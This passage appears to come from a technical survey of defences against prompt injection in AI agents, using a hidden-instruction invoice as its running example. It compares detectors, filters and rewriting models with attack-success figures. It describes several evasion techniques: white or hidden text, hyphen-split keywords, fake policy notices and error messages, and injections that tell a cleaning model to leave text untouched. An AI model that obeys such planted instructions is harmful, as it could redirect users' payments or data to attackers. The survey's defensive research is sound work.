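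The detector in *CrackedPDFs* is a trained classifier that combines the extracted text with features of the file's structure, such as text positions and drawing modes, instead of reading the page back. In tests, it missed 2 of 973 injected PDFs and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for injected instructions, received only the extracted text and found about a quarter of the injected files. Two classifiers that used only the file's structure also performed much worse than the combined one.

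False positives matter more than these scores suggest, because most invoices are harmless. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices, of which ten contain hidden instructions. At the 4% false-positive rate in *CrackedPDFs*, employees would have to check about 400 harmless invoices to find the ten, compared with about nine at PhantomLint's rate. Neither rate comes from real invoices, which may contain more small print than scientific papers do.

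Both tests used fixed attacks, and there are signs that unfamiliar ones would do better. *CrackedPDFs* tested its classifier on kinds of attack left out of its training. When the instruction was spread over the page as an acrostic, the classifier scored the injected file higher than its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%.

Journals and preprint servers have begun to add such checks to their manuscript screening, but there is little evidence about how well they work. *aiXiv* (2025), a platform for research by AI systems, extracts each character's size, colour, position and encoding, scans for white text, zero-width characters and known phrases, then calculates a risk score. Its description of the method gives no error rates. Boos's design deletes white and zero-size text automatically, but sends the manuscript to an editor if a text layer differs from the visible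 page. Boos argues that the mismatch is evidence of tampering, which silent deletion would destroy. The design is a proposal with no pilot data yet.

### Giving the agent a picture of the text

*Render Before Reading* (September 2026) uses rendering for a different purpose. Its method, Pictionary, draws the text that a tool returns in black on a white background and gives the model this image instead of the text. The user's request and the system prompt remain text. Pictionary does not search for hidden text or remove anything. It would make the white line in version B visible, because it draws the extracted words and not the original page.

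The method relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in an image than in text. Developers mostly use text to train models to follow instructions, while images appear in training mainly as things to describe. When the researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image, all six followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. When there was no conflict, the models followed image instructions almost perfectly.

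In the main tests, the researchers tried seven fixed attacks against ten models on each of 130 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office. They counted a pair as a success for the attacker if any of the seven worked. Using images instead of text lowered attack success on nine models, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had resisted every attack even with text. In a second test, where the user supplied the infected document, attack success fell from 75% to zero against GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64% against Grok 4.3.

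The researchers then let attackers adapt. One automated method learned short endings to add to an attack, and another used a language model to write and refine whole attacks. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours attacking the agent and could see its replies and tool calls. The researchers pooled all the attacks and replayed them on up to 45 pairs from AgentDojo's bank environment, the one closest to the invoice example. They counted a pair as broken if any attack worked on it.

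| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

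The fixed and adaptive columns cover different tasks, so the increase between them only roughly measures how much adapting helped attackers. Within each pair of columns, the effect of images varies widely by model. Images helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal against adaptive attackers but did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two strongest models improved by only two or three percentage points, perhaps because the attacks that still worked on them relied more on plausible content than on commands.

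*Render Before Reading* also compares Pictionary with three filters, using three attacks from the automated search and the test with user-supplied documents. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on each of three models with Pictionary, and 12.5% to 32.1% of the time with DataFilter, the best of the filters, which rewrites documents to remove injections. The researchers did not tune the attacks to each defence, so the ranking might reverse against an attacker who did.

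#### What it costs

Clean utility on AgentDojo changed little for most models, but it fell by nine percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and rose by seven for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changes in utility under attack varied more, from a loss of 14 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In longer customer-service tasks, three models each lost one to two points.

Performance fell more on programming tasks, because an agent that edits code has to reproduce the existing lines exactly. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because it had misquoted the original line rose from under 1% to 37%, although it could often try again. Images also increased the cost of running the agents by 26% to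 55%.

Exact copying matters for invoices too. When the researchers asked models to copy AgentDojo pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99.4% of all words right, but only 92.7% of those that contained digits or were part of email and web addresses. Many of the errors were in long numbers, where models repeated digits or miscounted zeros. Claude Opus 4.7 made no such errors. An agent with a weaker model could resist the thief's instruction and still get the supplier's account number wrong. Such errors may also have made a few attacks fail by accident. When the researchers counted attempts with wrong details as successes, the attack success rate for images rose by up to six percentage points.

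Pictionary's protection may not last. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers could unintentionally cause the same increase by training agents to work from screenshots. The method also doesn't help if the invoice is already a scan or a photograph, because the attacker's words then reach the model as an image, which is the situation Chen and colleagues exploited.

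A developer could instead give the agent an image of the original page, which would drop the white line in version B, as flattening does. *Render Before Reading* did not test this approach, which would fail against instructions that appear only after the image is resized.

### Visible instructions and honest hidden text

These checks find nothing in version C because its false notice about new bank details is visible. Saxton's visible note passed through extraction for the same reason. Drawing the text as an image may make an instruction less effective, but version C contains no instruction.

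The opposite error is to treat all hidden text as hostile. Web designers add hidden labels for screen readers so that blind users know what an icon button does. An agent that navigates by the page's text may need the same label to find the button that downloads an invoice. Many scanned PDFs also contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A rule that deletes all undisplayed text would leave the agent with no text from these files, whereas comparing the layer with the scanned page would show that the words match.

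Some people have good reason to hide instructions for AI. Murray found a preprint whose authors had hidden a request for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, so that they could tell if a reviewer had used AI. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that conference committees add hidden text to manuscripts to stop reviewers from handing their reviewing to chatbots. It reports that the altered pages looked the same in six PDF readers and browsers. A detector would correctly report such text as a hidden instruction, but that would not mean the paper's authors were cheating.

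PhantomLint reduces these false alarms by reporting only text that is both hidden and suspicious, so it ignores a hidden but ordinary button label. But it has to recognise instructions by their wording, and an attacker can write an instruction that looks like a label.

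## Filters that flag or cut suspicious passages

After extraction, the invoice is plain text, and an instruction filter searches it for passages addressed to the agent. Some filters classify the text as a whole and block it if it looks suspicious. Others remove only the suspicious passages and pass the rest to the agent.

### One score for the whole text

The simplest filter is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell injected text from harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in sizes of 22 and 86 million parameters (Munirathinam, 2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching*). The security company Protect AI made its detector by further training DeBERTa-v3, a small open language model. Models this small need little enough computing power to check every tool result. Because a classifier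 can only return a score, an injected instruction cannot make it do anything else.

A trained classifier can recognise rewordings that a list of fixed patterns would miss. Munirathinam tested such a list on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. It caught about 92% of the attacks that explicitly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler attacks that didn't.

Classifiers tend to flag harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about how prompt injection works. PIGuard is a classifier built to avoid this mistake. Its developers also released NotInject, a collection of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. Catching more attacks often leads to more of these errors. When Munirathinam added a component that matches text against known attacks while allowing for synonyms, the tool caught many more attacks in one collection, but its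 false-positive rate on 339 NotInject texts rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

As with checks for hidden text, when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, of which 100 contain an injection. A filter that detects 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will catch 99 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged document in 100 contains an attack. Perfect detection would catch only one more attack, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, which is still about ten for every attack.

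The company would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to bring false alarms down to the number of attacks. Few tests are large enough to confirm such a rate. A filter that flagged none of 339 harmless texts could still have a true rate of almost 0.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

False alarms are especially harmful if the filter withholds the whole text. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a blocking classifier by Dror Ivry and Oran Nahum on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the classifier was so strict with tool results that GPT-4o's clean utility fell from 69% to 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ended below 10%. On SEP, a test that plants questions in ordinary text, the same classifier missed almost everything, and attack success only fell from 68.3% to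 67.5%.

Filters also struggle with long documents, because an injected sentence makes up only a tiny part of the text. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Prompt Guard, apparently its first version, on documents thousands of tokens long. Prompt Guard flagged no harmless documents but missed 50% to 99% of the injected ones, depending on the task.

### Testing whether a text makes a model forget a secret

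A different kind of detector tests how a text affects a model. It gives a language model a random key, typically seven characters long, and tells the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, an instruction in the text probably kept the model from repeating it, so the detector flags the text. Otherwise, the text counts as clean. The attacker doesn't know the key, so they can't simply include it in the injection.

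This method, known-answer detection, began as a suggestion on social media. With an ordinary language model, it misses many injections and flags many clean texts. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved it by training the model to repeat the key when the text is clean and to omit the key when the text contains an injection. The detector works because its model follows injected instructions, which an agent should resist.

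The training alternates between an attacker and a defender. The attacker searches for injected texts that the current detector would pass, and the defender then trains the detector on these texts together with clean ones. To be useful, an injected text must also still work on the agent. The attacker therefore minimises the sum of two errors:

*error in repeating the key + α × error in carrying out the attacker's task*

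The first error comes from the detector's model and the second from the agent's model. α sets their relative weight. Liu and colleagues report that the finished detector caught existing attacks and attacks adapted to evade it.

Geng and colleagues found that the filter flagged every harmless text in all six of their long-document tasks. Rivalry probably doesn't explain this result, since Jinyuan Jia co-wrote both papers.

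A filter that correctly blocks a malicious input can still leave the user's task undone. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, ran DataSentinel on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that pairs ordinary language tasks such as spam detection and summarising with injected ones. DataSentinel correctly blocked every input, since all of them carried injections, but the model completed none of the users' tasks. A company that receives version B of the invoice, with its hidden instruction in white type, may still owe the supplier money, so a filter that removes the instruction and keeps the rest of the invoice would serve it better.

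### PromptLocate: finding the injected segment

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text that a detector has already flagged and tries to find the injected part. Checking each sentence separately works poorly, because an instruction may begin mid-sentence or span several sentences. PromptLocate instead works in three steps.

PromptLocate first splits the text wherever the meaning changes abruptly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. PromptLocate compares each word's embedding with the next word's and places a boundary where the similarity drops below a threshold. Jia and colleagues set this threshold at zero after trying five values. The segments are usually shorter than sentences.

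PromptLocate next looks for segments that contain instructions, using a version of DataSentinel trained on fragments of text. Suppose version B has eight segments and the order is in the sixth. PromptLocate submits the first four together, and the detector doesn't flag them. It then submits the first six, which the detector flags, and the first five, which it doesn't. The sixth segment must therefore contain the order. PromptLocate removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

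The detector may still miss parts of an attack that contain no instruction, such as the thief's account number in a separate segment. PromptLocate therefore checks the segments that follow each instruction. It uses the small language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable the later text is with and without the suspect segments before it. If the suspect segments make the later text less probable, they probably don't belong to the document, and PromptLocate removes them as long as the detector doesn't flag what remains. If it finds no suitable stopping point, it removes everything up to the next instruction or the end of the text, which on an invoice could include the total.

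Searching in groups makes up for a weak detector. Even after the extra training on 500 clean and 500 injected fragments, the detector missed 63% of injected segments when it checked them one at a time. In one test, an attacker split an injection across three consecutive product reviews. The original DataSentinel, which checked each review separately, missed 69% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. The retrained detector with group search missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%.

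On Open-Prompt-Injection, for each of seven attacks, PromptLocate found on average at least 95% of the injected words, and at least 95% of what it removed was injected. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, removing the passages it found cut attack success in the banking tasks from 65% to zero. In the workspace tasks, utility under attack rose from 30% to 63%, close to the 68% achieved without attacks. In the Slack tasks, PromptLocate found only 73% of the injected words, but attack success fell from 92% to 5%, so it had evidently removed the words that mattered most to the attacks.

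These results leave out the detector's errors, because the researchers gave PromptLocate only texts that contained an injection. In practice, an attack that the detector misses never reaches PromptLocate, and a false alarm makes PromptLocate search clean text for an injection. False alarms were constant in Geng and colleagues' tests on long, harmless documents. In a task where a model had to find the paragraph matching a summary, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 27%.

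PromptLocate is also slow. It took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card and 5.8 seconds on a fast one, which may be acceptable for the few texts that a detector flags. But on the long documents, the average time from input to answer rose from about ten seconds to more than twelve minutes.

### CommandSans: labelling words addressed to an AI

Das and colleagues, most of them at the security company Snyk, argue that data shouldn't contain instructions to an AI at all, so a filter can remove every such instruction without judging whether it is malicious. Their filter, CommandSans, checks each token, deletes those it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI, and passes the rest to the agent. It never blocks a document, so a false positive removes only some of the words.

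This approach let the researchers train the filter without any examples of attacks. They took 4,000 harmless samples from two public collections, one of tool use and one of general instructions, and had GPT-4 mark the parts addressed to an AI. They checked 100 samples from each run by hand and found that fewer than 5% were wrong. For a second version, CommandSans\*, they added about 5,400 artificial tool results containing injections to the training data.

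In one training sample, an email asks a man called John to send some documents and make a payment to the sender's bank account, then tells the reader's email assistant to forward bank statements to a stranger. GPT-4 marked only the instruction to the assistant. The payment request stays because it is addressed to a person. This is right for honest invoices, but a filter working as intended would also leave version C, with its visible notice of new bank details, unchanged.

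The filter uses XLM-RoBERTa, a small model that labels text and cannot follow instructions. It also adds less delay than a large model would. GPT-4 could have done the filtering, but it follows instructions, which leaves it open to attack. When given a text that told any program looking for instructions to skip certain passages, GPT-4 skipped them.

| Model on AgentDojo | Attack success: no filter | CommandSans | CommandSans\* | Clean utility: no filter | CommandSans | CommandSans\* |
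|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 89% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 79% | 68% | 74% |

Das and colleagues see no significant loss of utility in these figures. With only 97 tasks, differences of a few points may be due to chance, which probably explains part of GPT-4o's improvement, but Gemini's loss of 11 points with the first version is harder to dismiss. The averages also don't show that GPT-4o did worse with CommandSans than without a filter in AgentDojo's travel agency, where attack success rose from 11% to 22% and utility under attack fell from 64% to 39%. In the bank, however, attack success fell from 63% to under 1%, and GPT-4o completed all 16 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 12 without the filter.

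The researchers also trained a similar model to recognise malicious injections instead of instructions in general. It lowered attack success against GPT-4o only to 22%, which supports their choice to target all instructions. More training on attacks didn't always help. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables, code and other texts, attack success was 57% without a filter, 14% with CommandSans and 27% with CommandSans\*. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it was 29% with CommandSans and 5% with CommandSans\*. Neither version helped much with BIPIA's questions about code, because the filter removed the instruction but left the malicious code beside it.

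Expert attackers also tried to defeat the filter by sending malicious emails to a simple email agent. They could see which parts the filter had removed, and they revised their attempts accordingly. They succeeded in 34% of attempts without a filter and 2.8% with CommandSans. Most of the successful emails broke up key words with hyphens or other punctuation. One of the 360 submissions succeeded by presenting its malicious instruction as a set of compliance rules. CommandSans\*, trained later with random characters inserted into the text, lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

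### PISanitizer: obeying the text on purpose

PISanitizer gives the text to a separate language model that has no tools and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The filter then finds the words the model responded to and removes them. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts attackers in a dilemma, because the more strongly an instruction influences a model, the easier it is for the filter to find.

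The filter relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head assigns each earlier token a weight. PISanitizer has the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, generate only one token, and calculates a score for each token *k* of the document:

*score(k) = the highest value, over all layers, of the average weight that the heads in that layer give to k*

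Using the highest-scoring layer prevents the many uninformative layers from diluting a strong signal. PISanitizer then smooths the scores along the text, because an instruction normally consists of neighbouring tokens, and groups nearby peaks. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, PISanitizer deletes that group. It repeats the procedure up to five times in case the text contains several injections. In version B, the scores should peak at the white line, since the rest of the invoice contains few instructions for the model to follow.

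PISanitizer needs no training on attacks, only an existing model and a few settings. Geng and colleagues tested it on six tasks with long documents, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. Attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded between 27% and 100% of the time without a filter and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer. On documents without an attack, it removed less than one token on average and did not change task performance. When there was an attack, it found about 90% of the injected tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. The unnecessary cuts affected code completion most, lowering its score from 0.42 to 0.37. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds.

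Those documents contained few instructions apart from the injected ones. Agents handle many documents that contain other instructions, and the filter did more harm to normal work on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, PISanitizer cut attack success from 48% to 3% and raised utility under attack from 40% to 67%, but utility without an attack fell from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 tasks that the filter harmed, it had removed a harmless instruction that the agent needed.

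One of these was a request to pay a bill by bank transfer to a given account. An agent can't pay the bill without this sentence, but as with version C, the text alone doesn't show whose account it is. Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to find such sentences instead of deleting them, and then having a person confirm the payment or checking it against a security policy. This seems the better use for an accounts department because clerks would look only at invoices that contain instructions, although most invoices could contain them.

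PISanitizer also has nothing to remove when a text misleads the model without giving any instruction, as version C does. The researchers' example is a sentence that falsely calls a malicious software package the best one for a job.

### SONAR: comparing sentences with the task

Datta and colleagues' filter, SONAR, looks for sentences that don't fit the user's request. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used an existing model with 184 million parameters, trained on ordinary sentence pairs, not attacks.

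SONAR compares each sentence with the user's request in both directions. From the request to the sentence, it calculates an alignment:

*alignment = probability of implying − probability of contradicting*

The filter uses only the probability of contradiction in the direction from the sentence to the request, because an order to drop the current task contradicts that task. An ordinary fact scores near zero on both measures because it neither follows from nor contradicts a request to summarise a document.

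SONAR then measures how unusual each sentence is within its document. It converts the sentence's contradiction and alignment scores to standard deviations from the document's averages and adds them, so that high contradiction and low alignment both raise the total. Sentences at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average total become seeds, the starting points for removal. A contradiction score of 0.20 is low in absolute terms, but it stands out in a technical manual where the other sentences score about 0.02.

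An injected instruction may also fit the user's request. For example, "Pay this account instead" hardly contradicts a request to pay a bill. SONAR therefore also uses as a seed any sentence that the inference model classifies as a likely command. On an invoice, this rule could just as easily catch a legitimate "please pay within 30 days".

Injections often span several sentences, so SONAR extends the cut beyond the seeds. It adds neighbouring sentences that align poorly with the request and removes everything from the first to the last of them, including any harmless sentence in between. It also removes nearby sentences with a strong logical connection to a seed, such as "Here is my response", which would look harmless alone. When only the seeds were removed, attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

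With SONAR, no fixed attack against Llama 3 succeeded more than 2% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with short texts attached. On BIPIA, the attack success rate fell to 2% or less for emails, questions and summaries, and from 83% to 15% for code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences. SONAR took 42 to 325 milliseconds per text, much less than PromptLocate or PISanitizer, but the texts averaged fewer than ten sentences. None of the three benchmarks includes an agent that calls tools.

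SONAR removes the most suspicious sentence even if none is unusual enough to be a seed, so every harmless document with more than one sentence loses at least one. Datta and colleagues found that this lowered the utility score on clean texts by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five models, a loss they consider negligible.

However, the score is a poor guide to what would happen to an invoice. It measures whether the model's answer addresses the user's task, and by design excludes factual accuracy. An agent could lose the sentence with the amount due, guess a figure, pay it and still score well. The clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so SONAR was removing a large part of each.

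### What fixed attacks can establish

Stopping a fixed attack shows that a filter recognises that pattern in documents like those in the test. Jia and colleagues used one attack template, which presents the injected task as important instructions, in all 949 AgentDojo pairs. The pairs therefore provide good evidence about this template but little about differently worded attacks.

The pattern may also have been in the filter's training data. The 500 injected fragments used to train PromptLocate's detector came from Combined Attack, which joins several standard tricks, such as a forged answer and an order to ignore previous instructions. Jia and colleagues used the same attack to set the threshold for splitting texts, and their main test included it along with the separate tricks. PromptLocate gave only partial protection when Datta and colleagues tested it on BIPIA, where the injections are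 worded differently and appear in other places. It cut attack success from 83% to 59.5% for code, from 32% to 18.5% for summaries and from 26.5% to 15% for questions. It did not help with emails, where the attack success rate was 34.5% with it and 32.5% without it.

One component of the tool Munirathinam tested looks for sudden changes in writing style. It found every injection, with no false alarms, in a set of artificial documents that came with the tool. Munirathinam then generated 50 new business documents, 30 of them with reworded injections, and the component caught none of the injections.

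Comparing filters across papers is risky as well, even when they use the same benchmark, model and attack. This table shows attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo in two of the studies:

| Environment | PromptLocate study: no filter | With PromptLocate | CommandSans study: no filter | With CommandSans\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 65% | 0% | 63% | 2% |
| Travel agency | 54% | 6% | 11% | 11% |
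| Slack | 92% | 5% | 92% | 8% |
| Workspace | 23% | 6% | 23% | 1% |

Without any filter, the two teams measured nearly the same attack success rates in three environments, but in the travel agency environment one team's rate was almost five times the other's. They may have used different versions of GPT-4o or set up the agent differently. Comparing only the results with filters would therefore credit PromptLocate with an advantage in that environment that may come from the set-up. PromptLocate also benefited from starting with texts known to contain an injection.

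Tests with fixed attacks are still useful for ruling out filters, because a filter that misses well-known injections is unlikely to stop new ones. They also show fairly well how a filter would perform against attackers who copy published injections and never learn whether they worked.

The developers of these filters also tested them against some adaptive attacks. PISanitizer held attack success to 4% or less against six of them, and SONAR to 2.4% or less against three. However, developers may overlook weak points in their own filters, and outsiders' attacks have sometimes succeeded far more often. An ending that Datta and colleagues tuned against DataSentinel got 96.5% of injected texts past it, when none had passed before.

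## Filters in which a language model rewrites the text

A filter can also have a second language model clean the extracted invoice, then pass the cleaned copy to the agent. This model may recognise instructions that smaller filters miss. It has no tools, so an attacker who controls it cannot make it pay anyone directly.

The main difficulty is that the rewriting model reads the same hostile text as the agent would. An injection can include instructions to leave a passage unchanged or to report that the text is clean, and the agent then receives the injection in text that appears to have been checked. This attack worked on GPT-4 in tests by Das and colleagues. A model that rewrites the whole text can also introduce errors that a filter that only deletes text cannot, such as changing a digit in an account number.

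### Keeping the second model from obeying

One approach is to train the second model to copy text without following any instructions in it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, started with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with short texts attached. They made three altered copies of each example by inserting an instruction from another example into its text. The inserted instruction stood alone in one copy, followed a demand to ignore earlier instructions in another, and followed a forged answer in the third. The correct output was always the text without the insertion. The unaltered examples, a quarter of the training data, taught the model to copy harmless text in full.

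Early versions of DataFilter deleted the injection but then invented a continuation of the document. Wang and colleagues therefore shortened or emptied 35% of the training texts before inserting the injections, so that the model learned to stop where its source stopped. When a tool returns structured data, DataFilter cleans each field separately and reassembles the result, because rewriting everything at once sometimes broke the format.

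DataFilter also receives the user's request, so it can keep instructions relevant to the task. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary commercial model, without further training, as a guard that checks whether the text contains an injection and quotes any it finds. A simple program then finds the quoted words in the original and deletes them. The search allows any characters between the words, because models often misquote spaces and punctuation. The agent receives the rest of the supplier's text unchanged, so the guard model cannot introduce a wrong account number. An injection can still cause the guard model to report nothing.

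Shi and colleagues argue that a model that is vulnerable as an agent can still work well as a guard. In their tests, attackers achieved 55% of their goals against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of the injected tool results when used as a guard.

SIC, the system that Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, checks whether its rewriter is still working. It proceeds as follows:

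1. A program adds a harmless order to the end of the text, telling the reader to clean the windows.
2. A language model masks, rephrases or deletes every instruction in the text. Developers can repeat this step.
3. If the planted order is still there, something in the text has probably disabled the rewriter, and the agent halts.
4. Another model call looks for remaining instructions in the whole text and, optionally, in smaller pieces of it. If it finds any, the agent halts.
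5. Otherwise, the program removes the placeholders left by masking and passes the text to the agent.

To get through, an injection has to stop the rewriter from changing it while still letting the rewriter change the planted instruction. The published algorithm always plants the same sentence, so an attacker could try to write an exception for it, though a developer could easily vary the sentence.

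### Fixed attacks and ordinary work

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on 629 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo with four fixed attacks, and counted the attacker as successful on a pair if any of the four worked. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the guard, attack success fell from 54.5% to below 0.5%. These guards flagged fewer than 0.6% of harmless tool results, and utility under attack rose from 64% to between 69% and 76%.

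Weaker guards did much worse. GPT-3.5 could not explain the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the injected results. Adding a definition to its instructions lowered this to 16% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11%. The agent then completed only 51% of users' tasks under attack, fewer than with no filter. The smallest of the open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of harmless results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the injected ones. The version with 32 billion parameters performed almost as well as GPT-4.1.

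A guard might do well because it had already seen the benchmark in training. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo samples and asked it to continue them. Only 3.5% of its continuations were close enough to the originals to suggest memorisation. The model could still be familiar with the attack wordings, since they are public and many researchers reuse them.

Wang and colleagues compared PromptArmor with DataFilter on several benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 as PromptArmor's guard. They rebuilt PromptArmor from its description because its code was not available, and they changed its prompt to stop the guard from adding explanations.

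| Test | No filter | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o: attack posing as important instructions | 42.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent with GPT-4o: plain order | 34.4% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| SEP with Llama 3.1: plain order | 71.4% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
| SEP with Llama 3.1: order after a forged answer | 95.0% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Clean utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 81.4% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

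The first four rows show attack success. PromptArmor did well on the AgentDojo attack but missed many plain orders, which have no telltale phrases. It also lowered clean utility, a measure that Shi and colleagues did not include, by nine percentage points. The rebuilt version may explain some of the gap. DataFilter had an advantage on the SEP attacks because its training included plain orders and forged answers, although the test used different wordings.

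SIC stopped every fixed attack on four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, in the bank, Slack and travel environments. In these tests, Walter and colleagues masked instructions in a single rewrite, then checked the whole text once. Rephrasing instructions instead of masking them also stopped the attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the checker still classified some rewrites as instructions and other rewrites obscured the original task.

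SIC's effect on ordinary work seems larger than the minor loss of utility its paper describes. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 56% of tasks with SIC and 79% with Meta's PromptGuard. A detector that blocks text is unlikely to improve an agent's work, so SIC probably lowered the completion rate by more than 20 percentage points. It removed harmless phrases such as "Please note that". In one example, it changed "Please pay the amount" to "Payment can be made", and some models then did not pay. This is a serious problem for tasks whose instructions legitimately come from a document.

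DataFilter adds little delay. Wang and colleagues estimated from typical speeds and prices of commercial services that it lengthens an average AgentDojo task from 14.2 to 14.7 seconds with GPT-5.1, and from 3.0 to 3.6 seconds with GPT-4o, at an extra cost of less than 0.05 cents. SIC needs at least two extra model calls for each tool result, and more if the developer repeats the rewrite or checks the text in pieces.

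### Attacks written for the cleaner

Simply ordering DataFilter to let an injection through rarely works. Wang and colleagues wrote injections that addressed the filter by name and told it that the attacker's order was the clean data. On SEP, these succeeded 78% of the time against an unprotected Llama 3.1 and 0.3% of the time with DataFilter. On AgentDojo, DataFilter reduced the success rate from 16% to zero.

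A second test used a more capable attacker, a language model that had full knowledge of the defence and repeatedly rewrote injections, building on the most successful ones. It succeeded in 83% of cases with DataFilter and 93% with PromptArmor, compared with 100% without a filter. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. One claimed that an article was incomplete and that the full text was on another page. Such an attack doesn't need to take control of DataFilter, because the filter is trained to keep whatever helps with the user's request.

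Walter and colleagues tested SIC against the same kind of attack, using part of AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% without a defence and 49% with PIGuard, the best of the other detectors. Successful attacks on SIC took a median of 126 queries, about twice as many as on the unprotected agent. The 15% and the 83% are not directly comparable, because attack success rates on the unprotected agents differed between the two tests.

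The injections that got past SIC mostly avoided commands. Some described a workflow as a performance benchmark and included tool calls in a machine-readable format, which the agent carried out. Others imitated official notices of a policy already in force, or reported an error that the agent could supposedly fix by visiting the attacker's page. The planted order about the windows cannot reveal these attacks, because the rewriter is working normally and finds no instruction to remove. Walter and colleagues suggest banning structured tool calls in outside text. That would address the workflows, but a similar ban on policies and error messages would also block text from honest websites.

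They also attacked SIC's final checker on its own. It missed 99% of synthetic injections when it was given each text whole, and 35% when it was given the text in two or three pieces. Many of the injections it missed no longer worked as instructions after rewriting, and only four attacks succeeded across the 144 pairs in the bank environment. An attacker could still disrupt the agent's work, because the agent halts whenever the checker finds an instruction. Walter and colleagues did not count such disruption as a successful attack.

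Shi and colleagues report a much better result for PromptArmor against an adaptive attacker. Attack success was 0.34% when they used AgentVigil, a tool that generates new injections from feedback on earlier ones. But AgentVigil may just have found weak attacks. Those it developed against PromptArmor worked on an unprotected agent only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for those it developed against the unprotected agent. *PISmith* (2026) tests both DataFilter and PromptArmor with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and its results appear below with the other adaptive attacks.

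### When keyword rules did better

A filter that uses more computation does not always work better. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, June 2026) compared PromptArmor with two simpler filters. The paper studied models that write questions and answers about documents as training data for other models, so the test involved no agents or tools. The researchers inserted an instruction into the middle of each passage and measured how often the model's answer followed it. The 17 types of instruction included demands to reply with a fixed phrase, to refuse the question and to avoid summarising.

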